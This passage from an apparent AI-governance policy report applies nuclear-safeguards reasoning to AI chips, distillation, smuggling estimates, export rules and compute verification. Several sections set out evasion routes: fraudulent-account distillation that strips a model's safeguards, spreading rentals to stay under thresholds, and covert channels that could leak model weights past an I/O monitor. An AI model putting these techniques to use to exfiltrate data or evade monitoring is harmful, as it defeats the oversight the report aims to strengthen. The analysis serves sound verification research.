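| Train a model on bought chips | Data, skilled staff, a data centre | Misuse of a declared facility | Chip sellers, inspectors |
| Train on smuggled chips | The same, probably at a hidden site | Undeclared import | Customs officers, chip sellers |
| Train on home-made chips | The same, plus a chip industry | Processing in a hidden plant | Intelligence agencies, makers of chip machinery |
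| Train on rented chips | Data, skilled staff | Misuse of a facility abroad | The cloud company |
| Steal the weights | Chips to run the model | Undeclared import | The model's developer |
| Copy abilities from a model's outputs | A weaker model to train, some chips | None | The company selling access |
| Download an open-weight model and adapt it | Chips to run and adapt the model | None | Usually nobody |

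As in the nuclear case, the analyst removes the routes that a given actor cannot use. A criminal gang will not build a chip factory, but it can download a model or rent chips. China can use every route in the table. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies lawfully buy large numbers of advanced AI chips, rent more through the cloud, and make weaker ones at home. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, also lists smuggled chips as a source, and C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, describes Chinese universities buying restricted chips directly.

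The two paths in the nuclear example also have AI counterparts. A state that has promised not to train models above some limit could cheat more easily in a data centre that inspectors visit. Using a hidden one filled with smuggled chips would take more money and time, but might still be the better choice.

AI routes involve combining separate inputs more than nuclear routes do. On a nuclear path, one material changes form step by step. An AI developer needs chips, data, staff and perhaps an existing model, and can get each from a different source. A network can represent this if each node stands for everything the actor has gathered so far, but the number of paths then grows quickly.

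### When a route is lawful

When a treaty permits an activity, Allen and colleagues keep it in the network but set its detection probability to zero, because nobody needs to monitor it. This makes β equal to 1, removes the penalty from the formula, and leaves d as the payoff.

Downloading an open-weight model is lawful in most places, so this rule fits it well. If a download is the shortest route, its payoff is 1, the highest the formula allows. More inspections on other routes would not change the actor's choice, which makes the capability harder to control.

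The formula fails if experts grade a download 0 for difficulty, time and cost, because the shortest path then has a length of zero. Every other route gets a value of zero, and the download's value is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The analyst can fix this by counting the work of adapting the model and the cost of the chips to run it, which the zero grades leave out.

The download route is available only once somebody publishes a sufficiently capable model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so an actor who wants a new capability can often wait for it. Even if the experts disliked the delay enough to value waiting at only 0.3, it would still score higher than the hidden data centre, at 0.2, because waiting carries no risk of punishment.

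By this reasoning, open releases make cheating and theft less tempting. Allen and colleagues argue similarly that a state that may lawfully make bomb material in military plants has no motive to divert material from its civilian plants, so inspectors may not need to watch the civilian ones. This is reassuring when the state already has the weapon and the treaty accepts that. It is much less reassuring when the aim is to keep a capability rare, because a release that removes the motive to steal a model also gives the model to everyone.

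### Renting chips in another country

Renting chips was also mostly legal until recently. American export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could use the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" around the controls.

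OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data in total. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a data centre there, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and bring it home.

If each rented server held eight chips, a common arrangement, and each chip matched an H100, the employer had the equivalent of 2,400 H100s. In 100 days, they could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than Epoch AI estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, in November 2026. At that price, renting 2,400 chips for 100 days would cost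 about $41 million, which many companies could afford.

Counting the chips in China would not reveal any of this, nor would counting those in Malaysia, where every chip stays in its rack. The cloud company is better placed to notice because it knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long. It can also end the service at once, whereas a chip seller loses control on delivery. But the cloud company may not know who the customer really is. The New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba.

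An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power abroad. In the method's terms, the rule turned a permitted edge into a forbidden one, so detection and penalties now matter. People familiar with Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, told the Business Times that they expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. These are forecasts by unnamed insiders, made a week after the rule took effect. If they are right, the effects will reach well beyond China, because people elsewhere also download Moonshot's open models and would wait longer for new capabilities.

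### Copying a model from its answers

An actor who cannot obtain a model's weights can still learn from its behaviour. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's abilities without authorisation.

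AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, shows how little data a small project needs. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples, which they used to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The project combined two routes from the table, building on an existing model and training on a stronger model's outputs.

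According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. But it can transfer selected skills, some of which may be dangerous. Anthropic found that a student model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

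OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* made much more specific accusations, naming three Chinese companies and reporting about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven companies. The table shows Anthropic's main counts of exchanges, where an exchange is a request and Claude's answer.

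| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
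| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

These figures come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses, and they measure traffic rather than what the student models learned. Some of the growth may reflect better detection. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so part of the traffic was ordinary questions. However, both companies also saved answers for training.

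The American government went further than Anthropic. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Their chronology is imprecise in places. They list Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

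China rejected the charge the next day. Its foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (BNN Bloomberg, *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry defending distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials had said in a private meeting in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but had promised nothing concrete.

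Both sides are partly right, since distillation is not illegal in itself but large-scale copying through fake accounts breaks the American companies' terms. It is harder to say how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, including advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

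Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the delay was partly due to American companies' improved safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, and said a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. Distillation therefore seems to matter a good deal to Z.AI's schedule, but the company can also make progress without all the data it wanted. One delayed product and one anonymous source are not enough to show how much distillation and Z.AI's own design work each contribute.

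### Why detection has not stopped distillation

Anthropic detects a great deal of distillation, yet the campaigns have continued. The payoff formula suggests this is likely because the penalty, b, has been small. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren 2026) reports that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were candidates for an American trade blacklist in June 2026, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By mid-October, the government had still not blacklisted any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou 2026). If distillation is worth 0.8 to a company and the penalty is only 0.1, the company would stop only if the chance of detection exceeded 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 89%.

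The formula also overstates the defender's success here. Inspectors who catch a state diverting plutonium can expose the whole plan, and the formula gives the state nothing for a failed attempt. But when Anthropic closes a distiller's account, the distiller keeps every answer it has already collected and can open another account. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group. An analyst should therefore credit the distiller with part of d even after detection.

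Access is also easy to buy. Uren describes a grey market in which resellers register accounts in bulk and sell Chinese customers access to American models at 70% to 90% below the official price. The customers include students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies. Some resellers save their customers' exchanges and sell them as training data, so a company can obtain a teacher model's answers without querying the model itself. Some access is lawful. 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that OpenAI and Google confirmed serving Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. In those cases the provider would have to work out what a legitimate customer does with the answers.

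Better safeguards can still change a distiller's choice of target. Anthropic reports that Z.AI tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Z.AI behaved much like the state in the worked example, which took the less protected path. One American company's defences therefore partly move the problem to its competitors, so the security agencies recommend that AI companies share what they detect.

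Uren thinks the export controls that the United States briefly placed on Fable and Mythos would probably have prevented distillation, but only because they stopped almost everyone from using the models.

### How far to trust the grades

The method's numbers begin as expert judgements, which specialists in nuclear safeguards have questioned. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016), writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared proposed methods with historical evidence. They found that estimates of how long a state would take to complete a path can be very uncertain and open to bias, so inspectors could watch the wrong steps. Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) had reached a similar conclusion about judgements of a state's technical ability, and wanted analysts to assess the uncertainty in the underlying information.

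A government will object if inspectors seem to rank its country by reputation. *Prioritizing Acquisition Pathways in the State Level Concept* (2012), a study plan from Los Alamos, proposed ranking paths by a state's capabilities, possible strategies and relevant behaviour, such as how openly it cooperates, while avoiding subjective judgements about the state itself. Listner and colleagues hope that a standard calculation will treat states alike. Kim and colleagues describe replacing human judgement with algorithms as contentious. A standard formula still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the grades.

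Averaging the grades can give very different steps the same weight. A step that is almost impossible but quick and cheap could get grades of 3, 0 and 0, for an average of 1. A step that is moderately easy in all three respects, with grades of 1, 1 and 1, would have the same average. An analyst may also make a path look longer by describing one step as two, although the state would do the same work.

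For AI, the grades also go out of date quickly. A training route graded 3 for difficulty or cost today may warrant a much lower grade in two years, because the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year. Nuclear analysts rarely have to revise their grades this fast, because uranium enrichment does not get easier at that rate.

The AI routes also differ in what they yield. Every path in the nuclear network ends in material that a state could use in a weapon, so d can measure difficulty alone. Stolen weights give an actor the developer's own model, whereas distillation gives a partial copy and an open-weight download may be several months behind. The analyst has to define the end point as a particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and leave out any route that falls short of it, so the map depends on the ability chosen.

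Errors in the grades may still matter less than errors in β. In the nuclear example, if the experts underestimated the length of the hidden path by a third, so that it should be 6 instead of 4, the path's value falls to 0.33 but its payoff is still about +0.07. If instead the chance of detection is 35%, not 20%, the payoff drops just below zero and the state would do better to comply. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that no established model exists for estimating detection at hidden sites.

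Nobody knows the true chance of detecting the hidden plant, but an analyst can run the calculation over a range of figures. As that chance rises from 10% to 35%, the hidden plant's payoff falls from +0.35 to just below zero, while the declared plant's stays at −0.2. The hidden plant is the more tempting path throughout that range, so the next inspector should go there.

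## Accounting for AI chips and checking their declared use

To safeguard a declared nuclear plant, inspectors must be able to tell when material is missing. They do this through material accountancy, which checks the material present against the plant's records. Researchers have begun to develop similar accounts for AI chips. These can reveal missing chips, but chips that stay in place can still be used to train a prohibited model. Inspectors would therefore also need to check how the declared chips are being used.

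### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accounts cover a set period. Any difference between the amount that should be there at the end and the amount that inspectors find is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a storage facility starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. It should hold 105 kilograms. If inspectors find 103.5, then 1.5 kilograms are unaccounted for.

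The missing 1.5 kilograms may be only measurement error. If the errors in this balance have a standard deviation of 1 kilogram and inspectors raise an alarm at 1.65 kilograms, an honest operator has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 1.5-kilogram shortfall would not trigger an alarm, but a theft of 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity, almost certainly would.

Losses are harder to detect at large plants. If 800 kilograms pass through between counts and the error is 1% of that, the standard deviation is 8 kilograms. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors have to set the alarm threshold at 13.2 kilograms, and would then miss a loss of 8 kilograms 74% of the time. They can count more often, so that less material passes through between counts, and use cameras and seals to help detect losses that the accounting doesn't reveal.

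Most of this trouble does not arise with chips, because they are separate objects and a manufacturer can give each one a serial number. An inspector with good records would know exactly which chips were missing, but those records are hard to get.

### The gap at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the best-known case of a gap in the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. In the form of a material balance, the figures look like this:

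| Entry | Plutonium example | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 kg | None |
| Receipts | 40 kg | At least 136,000 processors |
| Shipments | 35 kg | Unknown |
| Closing stock | 103.5 kg | About 86,000 processors |
| Unaccounted for | 1.5 kg | About 50,000, if none left lawfully |

Without an entry for shipments, the balance does not account for processors that Megaspeed may have lawfully sold or returned. Others could have been in transit, in a warehouse, or at sites that Nvidia did not catalogue. The two main figures also come from different kinds of record. According to Crypto News Navigator, the import figure is based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, which might count a shipment twice if it passed through both countries. Nvidia's figure required converting servers and racks into processors. Smuggling would also explain the gap, but the balance alone cannot show which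 explanation is right.

American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed passed restricted chips to China. Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware, and a Megaspeed spokesperson described the company's services as permitted cloud activity. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and may have ties to China, which is a reason to investigate but does not show where any chips are. In November 2026, House Democrats requested records on the investigation, and lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

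The gap is large enough to deserve that attention. Epoch AI estimates that the missing processors are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, assuming most are B200s, newer chips with about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. A developer with that much computing power could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 26 days at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

Nvidia could settle part of the question by publishing a list of the serial numbers sold to Megaspeed and a list of those found, with dates. One visit would not be enough. Epoch AI's evidence includes a $120 million order large enough to trigger a mandatory Nvidia inspection of the installed equipment, yet the order's 2,400 chips are still on the list of alleged diversions. An owner could also move chips between two sites so that inspectors counted them twice, unless the inspectors compared serial numbers or visited both sites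 at once.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and roughly a third of China's. At the upper end, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

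Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, from the number leaving the lawful supply chain and from the number on sale. Every smuggled chip has to leave that supply chain and reach a user in China, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. The Megaspeed and Supermicro cases make up nine-tenths of this total. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. A Supermicro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the case did not name the company itself (Fortune, 2026). The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it explicitly identifies only $510 million worth as having arrived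 there.

Epoch AI reduces the alleged total to allow for false accusations and for chips that never arrived. For Megaspeed, it lets the number that reached China go as low as zero. It then increases the total to allow for smuggling that nobody detected, and this step matters most. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reductions, a figure chosen here to come close to Epoch AI's result:

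| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 80% | 162,500 |

The evidence is the same in every row. Epoch AI's central estimate of the detection rate is 25%, with a 90% interval from 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. Epoch AI based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). These are reasonable starting points, since a smuggler who is caught once may leave records of many earlier shipments. But nobody has measured the rate for chips, and Epoch AI acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence to determine it.

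The resale estimate avoids that guess by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, in line with newspaper investigations that found roughly 70 to 100. It assumed that each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a range so wide that the result depends heavily on a few large sellers. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, and scaled up the total to cover the rest.

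| Estimate | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined interval starts higher than either of the others because Epoch AI averaged simulated results from both methods, so an unusually low result from one was usually offset by the other. This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent. They are partly independent, since the first estimate relies mainly on indictments and the second on reporters who talked to vendors. But several brokers appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers on sale in China may be the ones in the Supermicro case. Both methods also depend on assumptions about how many of the chips are newer models. The combined interval is therefore probably somewhat too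 narrow.

Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending a CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took parts of its resale method from the same CNAS work. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose estimate is more independent, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. That is towards the top of Epoch AI's range, but SemiAnalysis published its figure in late 2026 and may be counting another year of smuggling.

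An analyst who relied only on public records would badly underestimate this trade. C4ADS searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data and found about $15 million worth of restricted chips, while the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases involved billions of dollars.

### American export rules in late 2026

The United States changed its rules twice in 2026, loosening them in January and tightening them in November. In early December they stood as follows:

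| Transaction | Rule |
|---|---|
| Selling the Nvidia H200 or comparable and weaker restricted chips to China | Licence needed; officials decide case by case |
| Selling more powerful chips to China | Licence needed; officials normally refuse |
| Selling restricted chips to a Chinese company's foreign branch | Licence needed; officials normally refuse |
| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller files reports |
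| Supplying a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese companies large amounts of computing power | Licence needed; officials decide case by case |
| Verifying where exported chips are | A bill before Congress |

The first row comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, previously presumed it would refuse these sales to China and Macau. An exporter must now certify, among other things, that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment before export. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the exporter must list remote users connected to China and several other countries.

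The laboratory test establishes what a chip can do when it leaves the United States, but it cannot show where the chip will be a year later. The requirement to list remote users comes closer to checking how the chip is used, but it relies on what the buyer reports.

The November rule closed much of the rental route (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). It covers data centres that supply companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau chose the five additional countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It issued the rule as "interim final", which let it skip the usual prior consultation (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). A data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies has until 17 February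 2027 to obtain a licence. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

The rental threshold is fairly low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If the 300 servers that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia held 2,400 H100s, they would have been at about three times the threshold. But 760 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. The threshold also applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a customer might spread its work among unconnected data centres to stay under it, although large training runs are slower and harder to manage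 that way.

The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. That removed the export classification for model weights, so U.S. export controls now focus even more on chips.

A requirement to verify chips' locations may follow soon. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish report of 9 December, states that the negotiated text of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but Bloomberg expected it to within days. Earlier drafts let the Commerce Department choose among several checks, including inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

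A location signal can work by timing. A computer at a known place sends a message that only the right chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so an answer that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from less than 500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore that received such an answer could therefore confirm that the chip was not in China. A slow answer proves little, since the network may be congested, and a disconnected chip gives no answer. The check also fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and answers from a different device.

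The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written confirmation and has an interest in the bill's success. Still, the physics of the timing check is simple, though protecting the key is harder.

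Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's March version mentioned "periodic" audits but did not require them to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can bring chips back for the count. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the IAEA has the right to visit at 24 hours' notice for a similar reason. The March version also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and hundreds of thousands of chips could leave the country in that time.

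### Checking what declared chips are doing

The November rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is running. Countries in an international agreement on AI would face the same problem on a larger scale, because each would want to check the others' computing without revealing its own models, data or code.

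Baker and four colleagues set out how states might do this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors would first check that a developer's declared work took place as described, and that the resulting models meet the rules. They would then check that the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres. (Finding data centres that nobody declared is a separate task.)

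The second check applies material accountancy to computing time instead of plutonium. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% efficiency can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer declares training and other work that used 2.9 × 10²⁵, about 2 × 10²⁴ operations are unaccounted for, which is twice the limit in the strictest draft agreement.

Inspectors would not know the efficiency exactly. If it could be anywhere from 35% to 45%, the total is uncertain by almost 4 × 10²⁴ operations either way, and the gap might be only measurement error. Counting operations is therefore much more like measuring plutonium in a large plant than like counting chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate how hard the chips worked, and they list better estimates of efficiency among the unsolved problems. Some training software also repeats calculations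 to save memory, so a cheat could overstate the repetition and use the spare time for something else.

Inspectors could check that the declared work is real by repeating part of it. A developer would save copies of a model at many points during training. A separate computer that both sides trust would start from one saved copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next copy. It would report only whether the two matched, so the inspectors would not see the model.

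Repeating all of the training would take as much computing as the original run, but inspectors can catch large frauds by repeating a random sample. Suppose training consists of 10,000 segments, the developer has falsified 1% of them, and inspectors repeat 300. The chance of missing every false segment is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. If only 0.1% are false, the chance rises to 74%. Sampling can therefore show that most of a declaration is true but will often miss a small lie, so inspectors need to decide how much hidden computing would matter.

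Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One relies on security features inside the chips, which could log their activity. Two use equipment outside the chips, namely taps on the cables between them and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If three layers each had a 40% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were independent, the chance that all three would miss it would be 6.4%. A state that controls the building, the equipment and the staff could make the failures coincide, so the real chance might be much higher.

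Checks inside the chips would reveal the most, but rival states would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. Off-chip equipment partly avoids this problem and can be added to existing data centres, although the strongest cable taps would need redesigned hardware.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., University of Oxford, 2026) proposes a more detailed version of the tap. It builds on several earlier ideas, including the "digital perimeter" that Harack and colleagues at Oxford described in 2025. The device would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and record a fingerprint of all data passing in either direction.

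The fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from a longer piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different one. Nobody can practically recover the data from the hash. A developer can therefore hand over a hash today without revealing the data, and cannot change the data later without being caught.

The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the developer kept the original data. Months later, the inspectors could select some hashes and demand the data behind them. The developer would send that data to a secure facility, where computers would check that it matched the hashes and then repeat the declared work. The inspectors would learn the results of these checks without seeing the data.

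The developer might try to smuggle information past the device by other means, for example in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their labels. The device would therefore release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite any parts of the labels that could carry a message. Some of those parts must contain random numbers, and whoever chose the numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides would choose them together. Each side would commit to a secret number, both would then reveal their numbers, and the device would combine the two so that neither side controls the result.

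The developer also needs to know that the inspectors are not stealing data. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, would give the developer a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. Each side could then check the other's equipment without having to trust it. This matters because no current technique can reliably show that a powerful state has not secretly tampered with a complex processor.

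The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. Computers can get slightly different results from the same calculation when they add numbers in a different order, so inspectors who repeat a model's work have to tolerate small differences. A developer could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this amounts to 40 million bits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leak out in less than three days.

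That is a worst case, since it assumes the data centre is running at full capacity and the developer controls every answer. Software that always adds numbers in the same order would nearly eliminate this leak, and DeepSeek has published such software for a leading model. Other leaks are much smaller. A developer who faked the timing of about 96 hardware failures a day could send roughly 1,000 bits, or a sentence or two of text.

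The device makes it hard to bring results out of the cluster, but it does not stop a developer from running undeclared work inside. A stolen or secretly trained model is far too large to leave by the smallest channels, but even a sentence could matter in some cases, since the answer to a research question may be a single formula. The device would therefore work best together with compute accounting, which is meant to detect the hidden work itself. Both would need physical inspections, because a hidden radio or a signal on the power line would bypass the device.

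### What states could use now

Most of the individual parts exist, but the complete systems do not. The table gives their condition as the two papers describe it:

| Part | Condition | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblower programmes, intelligence | In use in other fields | Protecting people who report |
| Security features in AI chips | Some versions already common | Designs that rival states could both trust |
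| Power meters and network taps | Basic components exist | Turning their readings into a reliable account of computing |
| Oxford recording device | Software simulation | A working device, then attempts to defeat it |
| Exact repetition of a model's work | Works under fixed conditions | Doing it at scale in a trusted facility |
| Complete system of six layers | Proposal | Funding, trials and agreement between states |

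The Oxford simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single fast data-centre link carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues note that other engineers have built similar filters at that speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That seems plausible, but a device that can withstand a determined government would take longer to make, because specialists would have to attack it repeatedly and fix the weaknesses they found.

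If two governments reached an agreement next month, they would have to rely mainly on counting chips and talking to people who might know of violations. Human sources can be effective in a large project. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 13%. With 20 people, it is 82%. These figures are invented, and fear could keep a whole group silent, but the number of people matters. As AI takes over more of the work in AI companies, fewer employees will need to know what a cluster is doing, and the checks that are ready today will become less useful, which is a good reason to build technical checks soon.

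## Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can count chips and check their use only in data centres they know about. A state or company that wanted to break an agreement could use one it had never reported, much as Iraq did with its nuclear plants. An inspectorate searching for such sites can miss a hidden one (the non-detection probability, β) or raise an alarm about a country that has kept the rules (the false-alarm probability, α). If it requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm, it will accuse fewer innocent countries but miss more guilty ones.

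### Four ways to estimate the chance of detection

Specialists can estimate β fairly well for a declared nuclear plant, because they know its layout and what it should contain. A hidden plant could be anywhere in the country, and nobody knows in advance which clue would give it away. Listner and colleagues write that specialists used to think β could not be estimated for hidden plants. They suggest four methods for estimating it, because without an estimate an agency cannot justify how it divides its budget between searching for hidden plants and inspecting known ones.

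The simplest method is to reason by analogy with declared plants. Inspectors who use all their measures at a declared plant have about a 10% chance of missing a violation, so the analyst assumes the same chance for a full search for hidden plants. If the inspectors use only half the measures, the analyst halves the chance of detection, from 90% to 45%. Allison and Herzog similarly took the IAEA's 90% target for detecting diverted material and applied it to undeclared enrichment in their model of secret programmes. Listner and colleagues concede that such a figure is almost impossible to validate. The 90% figure is probably too optimistic, since Baker found no sign that the IAEA has as thorough a process for finding hidden sites as it has for accounting. Halving the figure for half the measures is also doubtful, because losing tips from intelligence agencies would probably hurt detection far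 more than giving up local newspapers.

Another method divides the intelligence work into five stages: planning, collecting information, processing it, analysing it and passing on the results. The analyst estimates the chance of a miss at each stage and combines them, assuming that the stages fail independently:

β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃)(1 − β₄)(1 − β₅)

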